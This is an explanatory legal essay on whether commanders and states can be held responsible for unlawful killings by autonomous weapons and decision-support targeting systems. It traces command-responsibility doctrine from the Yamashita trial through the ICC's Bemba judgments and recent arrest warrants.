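# Autonomous weapons and deniability under the law of command responsibility

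## Autonomous weapons and three ways to deny responsibility

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is a rule of international criminal law that holds a military superior responsible for subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The rule developed for armies in which people picked the targets. Armed forces now also use weapons whose software picks targets, and software that proposes targets for people to approve. Since the 2000s, philosophers and lawyers have argued over who is responsible when such a system kills people whom the laws of war protect. If sometimes nobody is, these systems give commanders and governments a way to disclaim an attack, in addition to speed and range.

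### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without intervention by a human operator. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies nearly the same test. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the test is whether the system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

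In September 2026 an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of arms, agreed on a characterization along these lines. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November the member states failed to agree on negotiating a treaty. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. It applies even when people have named a category of targets, if the system itself determines which objects in that category to strike, but not when the people planning the attack have picked out the particular group themselves, such as one identified formation.

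The Phalanx, a gun system that defends US warships against incoming missiles, is an old example. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it among systems that states have fielded for decades and that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human firing each shot. It has caused little legal trouble, largely because its targets are munitions in flight.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve or reject. Israeli forces used such software in the Gaza war. Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) cites reports that operators there took an average of 20 seconds to approve AI-generated targets. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) distinguishes these tools from autonomous weapons but notes that both use the same technology to identify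 and select targets. The distinction matters to a prosecutor because, with a decision-support system, a person approved the target.

### A strike from target list to impact

In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to destroy the mobile air-defence radars that its enemy has hidden in a valley. It has a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its software finds something to hit.

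Developers made the first decisions years earlier, when they chose the sensors and the training data. They also set the level of confidence at which the software attacks and the target profile, which is the pattern of signals it treats as a radar. Reviewers then decided whether the weapon was fit and lawful to use. In the United States, according to DoD ManTech, a Defense Department programme, senior officials review autonomous weapons before anyone develops or deploys them, except for certain kinds.

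Next, the commander puts "air-defence radars" on the target list as a category, chooses this weapon over an air strike or a patrol, and sets the area and hours in which the munition may search. She must also judge whether the civilian harm she expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. An operator enters those limits, launches the munition and watches whatever it sends back. He may be able to call it off while the radio link holds. The software then compares sensor readings with the profile, selects an object and steers the warhead into it, without any human having judged that that particular object is a radar.

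Now suppose it is a television relay truck with a dish on the roof, and the crew die.

With a decision-support system, the brigade might have killed the same people through the same pattern-recognition error. The software would have ranked the truck among suspected radars, an operator would have approved the coordinates, and a pilot would have dropped the bomb. People have long worried about how much such approval means. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) described research on cockpit displays that label objects as friend or foe, and asked whether we can still hold a pilot responsible for acting on a label that turns out to be wrong.

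### When a killing is a war crime

A war crime is a serious violation of the laws of war for which a court can punish an individual. Those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters. They also permit attacks that kill civilians, if the attacker aims at a military target, takes precautions, and does not expect excessive civilian harm. The television crew's deaths therefore do not prove a crime by themselves.

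A crime requires a prohibited act and a mental element (*mens rea*), the state of mind specified for that offence. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives the examples of willfully targeting civilians and launching an attack knowing it would be disproportionate. An officer who sincerely mistakes a relay truck for a radar does neither. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, also has a general rule that a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime.

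That is why an honest mistake is usually not a war crime, though courts have disagreed over whether recklessness (acting while aware of a serious risk and accepting it) is enough for some offences. A mistake can also breach the duty to verify targets even if no one has committed a crime, and the state may then be responsible for the breach.

There are good reasons to require a guilty mind, even when people have died. Human Rights Watch bases its own case on deterrence and retribution, two purposes of punishment that both presuppose a culpable person. The threat of prison cannot deter an officer from an outcome she neither intended nor could foresee, and condemning her for it would mislead the victims' families about what happened. The requirement also matters in war because firing a missile at a vehicle may be a soldier's duty or a murder, and often the only difference is what the soldier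 knew and meant. Software can carry out the act, but it has no intent in the legal sense, so a court has to find the mental element in a human or acquit.

### Routes to an answerable party

Direct liability holds people responsible for their own part in a crime, whether they pull the trigger, commit the crime jointly with others, order it as a superior or help as an accomplice. A commander who sends a loitering munition over a market to kill shoppers is an easy case, since he has used it as he might have used a mortar. Human Rights Watch, the best-known defender of the view that autonomous weapons leave an accountability gap, accepts that anyone who deploys one intending to commit a crime can be directly liable. The relay truck case is harder because nobody in the brigade wanted to hit civilians.

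Command responsibility punishes a superior's failure to act, so the superior need not have taken any part in the crime. The prosecutor must prove that a subordinate committed an underlying crime, that the superior had effective control over that subordinate (the material ability to prevent or punish such crimes), and that the superior knew or should have known of the crime and failed to act adequately. The commander's failure therefore counts only if a subordinate committed a crime, and in the valley the "subordinate" that picked the truck was a program.

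A state that breaches an international obligation owes reparation but does not incur criminal liability. The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own. The claimant generally does not have to prove what any particular soldier intended. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state using it. Mako is less confident in his Lieber Institute article. He thinks it is difficult to attribute to a state what a system did unpredictably and without specific human direction, and he adds that victims who sue face state immunity and classified evidence. Those obstacles to suing are serious, but the argument from unpredictability is weaker, because soldiers are unpredictable too and states are still responsible for what their armies do.

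### Denying authorship, knowledge or decision

Deniability is the ability to disclaim an attack credibly, and there is more than one thing to disclaim.

A government can deny that an attack was its own. A crashed drone has no pilot for the other side to capture and question, and several armies may own the same model. This denial mainly helps a government defeat claims of state responsibility, because a claimant who cannot prove who launched the attack cannot attribute it to a state. It can also stop a criminal case by leaving investigators without a suspect.

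An officer is more likely to deny knowledge by saying "I could not have known". This denial threatens command responsibility most, since liability depends on what the commander knew or should have known. It also weakens direct liability where the offence requires knowledge. An officer whose weapon runs on machine learning can add that its makers did not foresee the error. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet examine and document the steps by which a deep-learning system, one that learns patterns from data through layers of artificial neurons, reaches a decision. Whether that excuses an officer who chose to use an opaque weapon is a separate and important question.

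Another speaker denies that a person made the decision, saying "the system chose". He may admit that the weapon was his and even that he knew it could fail, but he disputes that any human made the choice that killed the television crew. This denial challenges direct liability, which requires the prosecutor to connect a person's act and state of mind to the attack on those victims. It also complicates command responsibility, which requires an underlying crime, because a program that chose the target cannot have committed one. It does little to counter state responsibility if the state admits that the weapon was its own and that its forces launched it.

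Decision-support systems allow a variant in which the commander points to the operator who approved the target, and the operator points to the ranking on the screen. The draft that the CCW experts were discussing in March 2026 said that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, a principle that campaigners welcomed in Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). A court that accepted this principle would still have to decide which person was responsible.

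### Gaps by accident and by design

Some responsibility gaps arise through no one's fault. Suppose that the brigade's suppliers had tested the munition in realistic terrain, with relay trucks among the test objects, and that the commander had good reason to think the valley was empty of civilians, but the software still failed in a way no engineer had seen before. No one would be criminally responsible, because no one had a guilty mind. The same is true when a human gunner makes an honest mistake, so this kind of gap is not unique to machines, though machines may produce more of it.

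Other gaps in responsibility are created deliberately. A commander might tell her staff not to show her test reports. A ministry could divide design, approval and launch among so many offices that nobody knows enough to be at fault, or send out unmarked drones with the data logging switched off. An officer may also exploit a gap he did not create. For example, he might learn after the third strike that the munition mistakes television dishes for radars, and keep launching it over towns because each death will look like a malfunction.

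The distinction matters in court because arranging a gap is an act, done with a state of mind. Someone who deliberately avoids confirming what she strongly suspects is wilfully blind, and many legal systems treat wilful blindness much as they treat knowledge. The officer who keeps launching has actual knowledge of the defect. The law may therefore already cover an arranged gap, but guilt may still be hard to prove, especially if the arrangement has also removed the evidence.

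Several critics expect people to exploit autonomous weapons to avoid responsibility. Human Rights Watch predicted in 2015 that operators and programmers would each try to shift blame to the other. In 2025 it warned that operators might use autonomous weapons more readily in dangerous situations if they believed that programmers and manufacturers would bear the responsibility. These are reasonable inferences from incentives rather than observations of how commanders have behaved.

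### The accountability-gap thesis

An accountability gap is unlawful harm for which no person or state is answerable under existing law. The philosophical argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap comes from Sparrow, who starts with a deliberately stark case. An aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system made no targeting error and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

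Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who deploy it accept the risk. The more the system learns from experience, the less its makers can predict or control it, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because we already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, since the officer would be blamed for choices she did not control. Nor can the machine be held responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer in a way we find morally compelling. He compares such weapons to child soldiers,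 who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not responsible for what they do.

Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths in war, so he judges deploying these weapons unethical. His argument about fairness concerns machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. He granted that the weapons existing in 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. The invented munition over the valley, which matches signals to a profile, is much more like his artillery shell than his bomber.

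In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that direct liability would fail unless someone intended to use the weapon criminally. It argued that command responsibility would also fail, because a robot cannot commit a crime or be punished, and commanders often could not foresee or stop what it did. Civil suits, in its view, would fail because of military immunity and the difficulty of proving a defect. It called for a ban. *A Hazard to Human Rights* restates the argument as a breach of the right to a remedy, which obliges states to prosecute serious violations and make reparation, and puts more weight on the opacity of AI. The argument is narrower than the word "gap" suggests. In 2015 the organisation was writing about weapons without meaningful human control, which it believed did not yet exist. Its concern was individual accountability, since it thought the state using such weapons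 could be held responsible fairly easily.

The opposing view is that an autonomous weapon, however sophisticated, is a tool, and that the people who use it are responsible for what it does. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that responsibility stays with those who delegate the task, who ought to know the machine's limits. He holds that commanders and soldiers share blame for wrongful killing by such weapons much as they always have, and that the new technology requires more foresight and competence of them.

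## Command responsibility from Yamashita to Bemba

Schieman's view that commanders will share the blame for autonomous weapons much as they always have depends on how much blame they have borne for the actions of soldiers. The evidence comes from a small number of trials since 1945. The judges in all of them accepted that a commander can be criminally liable for failing to act, but they disagreed mainly about what he must have known at the time.

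The idea behind command responsibility predates the trials. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) traces the doctrine to the principle of responsible command, under which an officer stands in for the state and becomes the "guarantor" of the laws of war among his troops. The Hague Regulations of 1899 required militias that wanted the rights of lawful belligerents to have a commander responsible for his subordinates, but attached no criminal penalty to his failure.

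### Yamashita

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, eleven days before American troops landed. Over the following months, Japanese forces murdered and raped civilians and prisoners across the islands. The worst atrocities took place in Manila in February 1945, where naval troops did much of the killing. Those troops were formally under Yamashita's command, but he had withdrawn to the mountains of northern Luzon, and American attacks had wrecked his communications.

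A US military commission of five generals, none of them a lawyer, tried Yamashita in Manila from October to December 1945. The charge alleged that he had "failed to discharge his duty as commander to control" his men, and so permitted their crimes. It did not allege that he had ordered the atrocities or known of them. The commission convicted him and sentenced him to hang. Its opinion called it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but said that he may be criminally liable where such crimes are widespread and there is "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control the criminal acts".

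That sentence doesn't make clear whether the generals believed Yamashita knew. They may have inferred that he did from the scale of the killing, or punished him for not finding out, or punished him for the post he held. Parks's *World War II Trials* gives the "ill-worded opinion" as one of the main reasons the case has stayed controversial, along with a book by one of the defence lawyers and the US Supreme Court's review of the case.

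In February 1946, the Supreme Court voted six to two not to intervene. Chief Justice Stone held that the law of war gives a commander an affirmative duty to take measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances" to protect civilians and prisoners. The majority decided only that the commission had authority to try Yamashita and that the charge described a violation of the law of war, and it did not weigh the evidence.

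Justice Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had charged Yamashita with taking part in the atrocities, ordering them or knowing of them. He wrote that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and were now condemning him for losing it. Justice Rutledge objected mainly to the trial, in which the commission had admitted hearsay and statements from witnesses whom the defence could not question. He also discussed what Yamashita knew. *Law Reports Vol 4*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's account of the case, covers that issue under a separate heading. The Army hanged Yamashita less than three weeks after the ruling.

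Lawyers still cite the Yamashita case as a warning against strict liability, meaning punishment without fault. Stone's formula is less severe than the verdict because it requires a commander to do only what is in his power, so a commander who could do nothing has not breached it. The Supreme Court declined to examine whether Yamashita was in that position.

### The German generals

Two American tribunals at Nuremberg took up the question of knowledge in 1948, with better evidence, because German headquarters had kept their files.

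The defendants in the Hostages case were generals who had commanded in the Balkans, where German troops shot up to a hundred civilian hostages in reprisal for each German killed by partisans. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who received a life sentence, denied knowing of many of the killings. The judges held that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports sent to his own headquarters, since they are sent there for his benefit, and that he must ask for more information if the reports are incomplete. A general who fails to obtain full information, they wrote, "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defense".

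The judges in the High Command case were more lenient. They held that a position in the chain of command does not by itself make someone a criminal. Guilt requires a personal failure, and a failure of supervision must amount to "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates". They also accepted that a high commander cannot follow every detail and may assume that responsible subordinates will carry out their tasks legally. This helped Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, who had led an army group in the invasion of the Soviet Union. The tribunal was not satisfied that he knew of the mass murders that SS killing squads committed in his area. It convicted him only for passing on an order that freed soldiers from prosecution for crimes against Soviet civilians, and sentenced him to the three years he had already served.

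The judgments on List and Leeb set out two positions that courts have argued over ever since. Under the Hostages approach, used for List, a commander's ignorance is no excuse if he failed to ask, while the High Command approach, used for Leeb, lets a senior officer rely on the system below him until he has some sign that it has failed.

### Medina and Additional Protocol I

Captain Ernest Medina commanded the American company that killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in March 1968. At his court-martial in 1971, prosecutors argued that he had learned during the morning what his men were doing and had let it go on. Medina testified that he found out too late. The military judge told the jury that the law required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act", and that they could not infer knowledge from his position as commander. The jury acquitted him in about an hour.

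The instruction was narrower than the Army's 1956 field manual, which held a commander responsible if he knew *or should have known*, through reports or other means, that his troops were committing war crimes. It was also narrower than any standard an American tribunal had applied to a German or Japanese general.

States first put command responsibility into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 86(2), superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude", that he was committing or was going to commit it, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power. Article 87 requires commanders, in peacetime and war, to make sure that their troops know the rules, to prevent and suppress breaches, and to report them.

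In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which judges still rely on, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that Article 86 concerns only a superior who has a personal responsibility for the perpetrator because the perpetrator is under his control, not every superior in the line of command. Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison reproduce this passage in their 2018 separate opinion at the ICC. The ICRC adds that this category includes more than the officer who gives direct orders, and that the duties of a sergeant, a battalion commander and a divisional commander differ.

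### The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals

The United Nations tribunals of the 1990s could punish a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of subordinates' crimes. Their judges had to decide whether those words covered an officer who had no information because he had not looked for any.

The leading case concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Serb detainees in 1992. The trial judgment of November 1998 divided the doctrine into the elements that courts still use: control over subordinates, knowledge and failure to act. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, whatever his formal title. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a local military coordinator, because he had no command over the camp or its guards.

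On knowledge, the trial judges required the superior to have information in his possession that would put him on notice of the risk of crimes "by indicating the need for additional investigation". The Appeals Chamber agreed in February 2001. The information can be general and need not prove anything. A report that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission, may be enough. But the information must have been available to the superior. The Appeals Chamber rejected the prosecutor's argument for a duty to know, because the tribunal's statute did not punish a superior for neglecting to acquire knowledge.

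Between the two Čelebići judgments, another trial chamber took the opposite view. It was trying Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat colonel in central Bosnia, where troops killed more than a hundred Muslim inhabitants of the village of Ahmići in April 1993. The chamber held in March 2000 that ignorance is no defence where it results from a commander's negligence in carrying out his duties, and sentenced Blaškić to 45 years. In July 2004 the Appeals Chamber rejected that reading and endorsed Čelebići. It also overturned most of the convictions, largely because of documents that emerged after the trial, and cut the sentence to nine years.

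Ignace Bagilishema's case settled the same point for the Rwanda tribunal. He was the mayor of a commune where thousands of Tutsi died in the 1994 genocide, and his trial judges acquitted him in 2001. The Appeals Chamber dismissed the prosecutor's appeal in 2002 and warned that references to "negligence" in command responsibility were likely to confuse. It also distinguished between knowing that massacres were going on, as Bagilishema and everyone else in Rwanda did, and having information that would have put him on notice that his own subordinates might commit crimes.

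By 2004 the tribunals had settled that a superior need not seek out information about his subordinates' crimes but may not ignore the information he receives. This rule is workable for an army with a functioning reporting system, but it favours an officer who has let his reporting system decay, because less information reaches him.

### Article 28 and the choice of knowledge test

The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, sets different knowledge standards for military commanders and other superiors. Under Article 28(a), a military commander, or a person effectively acting as one, is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing or about to commit them. Under Article 28(b), other superiors, such as ministers or officials, are liable only if they knew, or "consciously disregarded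 information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and only for crimes within the activities they were in charge of.

Judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) first interpreted the military test in June 2009, when they confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba. According to O'Sullivan's *New court, same division* (2022), they held that the test covers a commander who has been "merely negligent in failing to acquire knowledge". They read it as imposing an active duty on commanders to find out what their troops are doing, whether or not any information about crimes was available at the time. The Blaškić trial judges had taken a similar view, which the Yugoslavia tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected.

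| Test | Key words | What the prosecutor must prove about the superior's mind | If the superior carelessly never found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina instruction (1971) | "actual knowledge" | He knew that troops were committing crimes or about to | Not liable |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) (1977) | "information which should have enabled them to conclude" | He knew, or held information that pointed to the breach | Not liable if no such information reached him |
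| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | "had reason to know" | He knew, or had information that put him on notice and called for inquiry | Not liable |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a), military commanders | "should have known" | He knew, or would have known had he done his duty | Liable on the 2009 reading; ICC judges have since disagreed |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b), civilian superiors | "consciously disregarded information" | He knew, or put clear information out of his mind | Not liable |

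If the same colonel's men are looting villages, but no report has reached him and he has not asked for one in two months, he is liable under only one test in the table, Article 28(a). If he has received a single complaint from a village priest, he may also be liable under the tribunals' test, because a complaint is a reason to inquire. A defence minister who received the same complaint would probably not be liable, since it hardly amounts to information that clearly indicates crimes. The choice of test would matter a great deal to a colonel using software whose workings he cannot inspect.

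### Control and the duty to act

A superior's knowledge matters only if the superior had subordinates to control. The Čelebići appeal judges required effective control whether the superior held a formal rank or had authority only in practice. Substantial influence is not enough. Judges look for signs such as the power to give orders that people follow, to discipline them, or to remove them from a post. The test presupposes human subordinates, and whether a weapon could count as a subordinate is a separate dispute.

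A superior who has control and knowledge must take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes, or submit the matter to the authorities who can investigate and prosecute. These duties are separate, so a captain who learns of a planned massacre and lets it happen does not escape liability by reporting his men the next day. If he learns of it only afterwards, he can still become liable by suppressing the report.

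Article 28 also requires, in a phrase absent from the earlier tribunals' statutes, that subordinates committed the crimes "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly. On its face, this phrase requires causation. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*, Steiner (2016) thought that her colleagues on the Bemba trial bench should have developed their reasoning on the law of Article 28 further. The meaning of "as a result of" became one of the points on which the court divided.

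### Bemba before the ICC

Bemba led the MLC, a political movement in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and was commander-in-chief of its army. In October 2002 he sent troops across the border into the Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, defeat a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and looted.

In March 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba under Article 28(a) of murder and rape as crimes against humanity and of murder, rape and pillaging as war crimes. It later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The trial judges found that he had actually known of the crimes, so they did not need the "should have known" test. They also found that he had wide powers over his force, since he controlled its money, could open inquiries and convene courts-martial, and eventually ordered it home. In response to the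 allegations, Bemba had set up an inquiry and later a commission, sent a mission to the town of Sibut, had some soldiers court-martialled, addressed his troops, and written to the UN representative in the Central African Republic and to a human rights federation. The trial judges found these measures inadequate in mandate, execution or results, and concluded that he had taken them mainly to protect the image of his movement.

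Three of the five appeal judges reversed Bemba's conviction in June 2018. They first removed most of the individual crimes from the case because the prosecution had not properly included them in the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. They acquitted him of these solely on the question of whether he had taken all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority did not decide whether he lacked control over his troops or knowledge of their crimes.

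The majority held that a commander need not use every available measure. He may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including its effect on current operations, and choose the least disruptive one that he can reasonably expect to work. A court must identify what he should concretely have done, given what he knew at the time, rather than just compare the crimes with a list of measures he might have taken. The trial judges had faulted Bemba, for example, for not moving his troops away from civilians, but nobody had told him before the trial that this was part of the case against him. He submitted that, had he known, he would have argued that moving them was unfeasible or risked deaths from friendly fire.

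The passages on distance have attracted the most attention. The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced "as a remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. The trial judgment did not mention a witness's explanation that MLC investigators depended on the Central African authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians. It also did not address Bemba's uncontested statement that he had written to the Central African prime minister asking for an international inquiry. The majority conceded that none of this had made it impossible for him to investigate, but considered that it limited his power and that the trial judges had assessed him as if he had no such limits.

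The majority's treatment of Bemba's inquiries may matter more in the long run. The majority reasoned that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must not interfere with it, so he is not automatically responsible for its failings. To hold him responsible, a court must establish that the shortcomings were serious, that he knew of them, that it was materially possible to correct them, and that he had the authority to do so. In the majority's view, bad motives do not make an otherwise adequate measure inadequate. The majority left room to punish a commander who sets up a sham inquiry, since it noted that the trial judges had never found that Bemba deliberately limited his investigators' mandates.

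Judges Monageng and Hofmański, in their ICC dissent (2018), would have confirmed the conviction. Critics outside the court objected that the ruling seemed to make it easier for other absent commanders to escape liability. One of the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* wrote that the majority had set the bar "quite low", although the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 point to high expectations. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* accepts that distance can affect a commander's knowledge, control and available measures, but denies that distance alone excuses him.

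Read strictly, the majority agrees with Amnesty, since it created no defence of remoteness. A commander with a radio, a staff and a chain of reports may be far away and still well able to act. But the majority did change the burden on the prosecutor, who must now specify in advance the measure the commander failed to take and show that it was practicable from where he was. Bemba could point to a foreign state that controlled access to the villages, an argument that a commander could not make if he chose to stay far from his own forces and had video of every strike.

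### What the Bemba judges left open

The five judges disagreed so much that they produced three opinions besides the majority's judgment. Eboe-Osuji (2018) gave his own reasons in *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, six days after the acquittal. *Leila Sadat on Bemba Gombo Reversal* (2018) contrasts the outcome with the Čelebići judgment, which analyzed the statute and customary law and fully cited its authorities. It objects that in Bemba the lengthy treatment of the law appeared in the dissent, which is not binding.

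Before the appeal hearing, the court asked the parties whether "should have known" differs materially from the tribunals' "had reason to know", but it did not answer the question in its judgment. Monageng and Hofmański thought that Article 28 contains a single mental element covering both knowledge and "should have known". Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought the two were fundamentally different. They compared a commander who should have known to a doctor who sees symptoms but has not made a diagnosis because he failed to examine the patient, and a commander who knows to a doctor who has made the diagnosis but failed to treat the illness.

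They set a high standard for knowledge, requiring the commander to be virtually certain that his subordinates committed crimes. Allegations, even with credible supporting evidence, usually belong under "should have known". They would have given Bemba the benefit of the doubt over radio reports of his troops' crimes, because witnesses described senior MLC officers, and in one case Bemba himself, as distrusting the media. They also consider it insufficient for a commander to be aware of a generic risk that troops may commit unspecified crimes, since every military operation carries that risk. In their view, this risk obliges him to train and discipline his men and give them proper rules of engagement, but he need not do more until he learns of something specific or of an established pattern.

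They also described "should have known" as awareness that "something is going on" without clear information about what, when or who. An officer with that awareness has at least a hint, so their reading is closer to the tribunals' test than to the 2009 decision, under which an officer with no hint could be liable for not having asked. Eboe-Osuji went further in the commander's favour and, according to O'Sullivan, required a wilful failure that truly amounts to conniving in the crimes or condoning them. It is therefore uncertain whether a merely careless commander is guilty under Article 28. The court's only conviction under the article rested on actual knowledge and was overturned.

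Van den Wyngaert and Morrison also doubted whether Article 28 is the right tool for the most senior officers. They argued that no general can effectively control thousands of individual soldiers, so the main duty to prevent and report rests on the platoon or section commander. The general's job is to see that the officers immediately below him do theirs, and to replace or support the ones who fail. The High Command tribunal had made the same argument seventy years earlier. The argument is realistic about how armies work, but an army with enough levels of command can use it to push responsibility down to a lieutenant.

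The judges split on causation. Steiner in 2016, and the pre-trial judges before her, had asked only whether the commander's omission increased the risk of the crimes. Monageng and Hofmański accepted that approach. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison rejected any causal requirement. They argued that a failure to report a crime after it has happened cannot have caused it, so the requirement would make meaningless the part of Article 28 that punishes failures to report. They said a prosecutor who argued that impunity for one crime encouraged the next would have to show that the later offenders knew about the earlier crime and the commander's inaction, and that this weighed in their decision. They also argued that a superior who does nothing leaves the risk unchanged. The treaty's wording does not help much because, as they noted, "as a result of" can attach either to the crimes or to the commander's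 responsibility in English, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, while the French and Chinese texts favour the second reading.

Their point about reports after the fact is hard to answer. Their point about risk is weaker because it depends on the baseline. The law normally compares an omission with what would have happened if the person had done his duty, and by that standard a commander who does nothing increases the danger to civilians. Courts convict a parent who lets a child drown, for example, even if he did not create the danger.

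### The subordinate's crime or the commander's own?

These quarrels reflect a deeper disagreement about what the commander is guilty of. If his soldiers commit murder and he culpably fails to stop them, a court could convict him of murder, treating command responsibility as a mode of liability, a way of being party to someone else's crime. Or it could convict him of a separate offence, dereliction of duty, and sentence him for that.

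International courts tend to hold commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes rather than for a separate offence of dereliction of duty. Bemba was charged with and convicted of murder, rape and pillaging. Eboe-Osuji argued that Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court", and dereliction of duty is not one of them. He classed the doctrine as a special form of accomplice liability and justified it by endangerment.

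It is hard to justify holding a negligent commander culpable for a murder he neither joined nor wanted. The problem is worst for crimes that require a special purpose. A subordinate commits genocide only if he intends to destroy a group, yet under a negligence standard his superior could be guilty of genocide for carelessly failing to learn of it. Some judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal tried to avoid this result by interpreting responsibility "for" the crimes as responsibility "because of" them, so that the crimes trigger the commander's liability but are not attributed to him. The tribunal's majority view was that the doctrine is *sui generis*, in a class of its own. Darryl Robinson, a Canadian scholar whom O'Sullivan discusses at length, considers a new category unnecessary because he sees the doctrine as ordinary accessory liability, which never required accessories to share the perpetrator's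 full intent.

Whether a commander is treated as an accomplice to his troops' crimes or as guilty of neglecting his own duty affects whether he is labelled a murderer or a negligent officer, and what sentence he receives. It also affects whether causation must be proved, as it normally must for an accomplice but not for a dereliction of duty. Finally, it affects whether a new commander is liable for failing to punish crimes that his troops committed before he took over. In the Yugoslavia tribunal's Hadžihasanović case, the Appeals Chamber held by three to two in 2003 that he is not. If the offence were dereliction, his failure to punish those crimes would be as bad as his predecessor's.

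O'Sullivan concludes that current law makes command responsibility a mode of liability, but that a separate offence would be better because courts could punish careless commanders for what they actually did. Germany has partly adopted this approach. Its 2002 code of international crimes punishes a superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime in the same way as the subordinate, and has separate, milder offences for negligent supervision and failure to report. This seems the soundest of the available arrangements, since it reserves the heavier verdict for commanders who knew about the crimes while still allowing courts to convict those who neglected to find out. The drawback is that victims of a massacre may reasonably feel that a conviction for poor supervision does not describe what happened to them.

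### Pending warrants and national law

The next judgment on Article 28 could come from one of several ICC cases in which judges have issued arrest warrants. Most of these cases concern attacks from a distance. In March 2024 the court issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network in the winter of 2022–23. In June 2024 it issued warrants over the same campaign for Sergei Shoigu, defence minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. In all four warrants the judges cited Article 28 as an alternative to direct liability for committing or ordering the crimes.

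In November 2024 the pre-trial judges issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister, as alleged co-perpetrators of starvation as a method of warfare and of crimes against humanity. For the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians, the judges instead applied the article to both men as *civilian* superiors, and found that the prosecutor's material supported the charge for only two incidents. At a trial on that charge, the prosecutor would therefore need to prove that they knew of their subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. In July 2025 the judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrants while its challenge to the court's jurisdiction was pending.

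All six men were still at large at the end of 2025, and the ICC does not try defendants in their absence. Even a trial might not develop the law on Article 28. Buchan and Tsagourias note that when prosecutors prove both direct liability and command responsibility for the same conduct, direct liability takes precedence and the defendant's rank is only an aggravating factor in sentencing.

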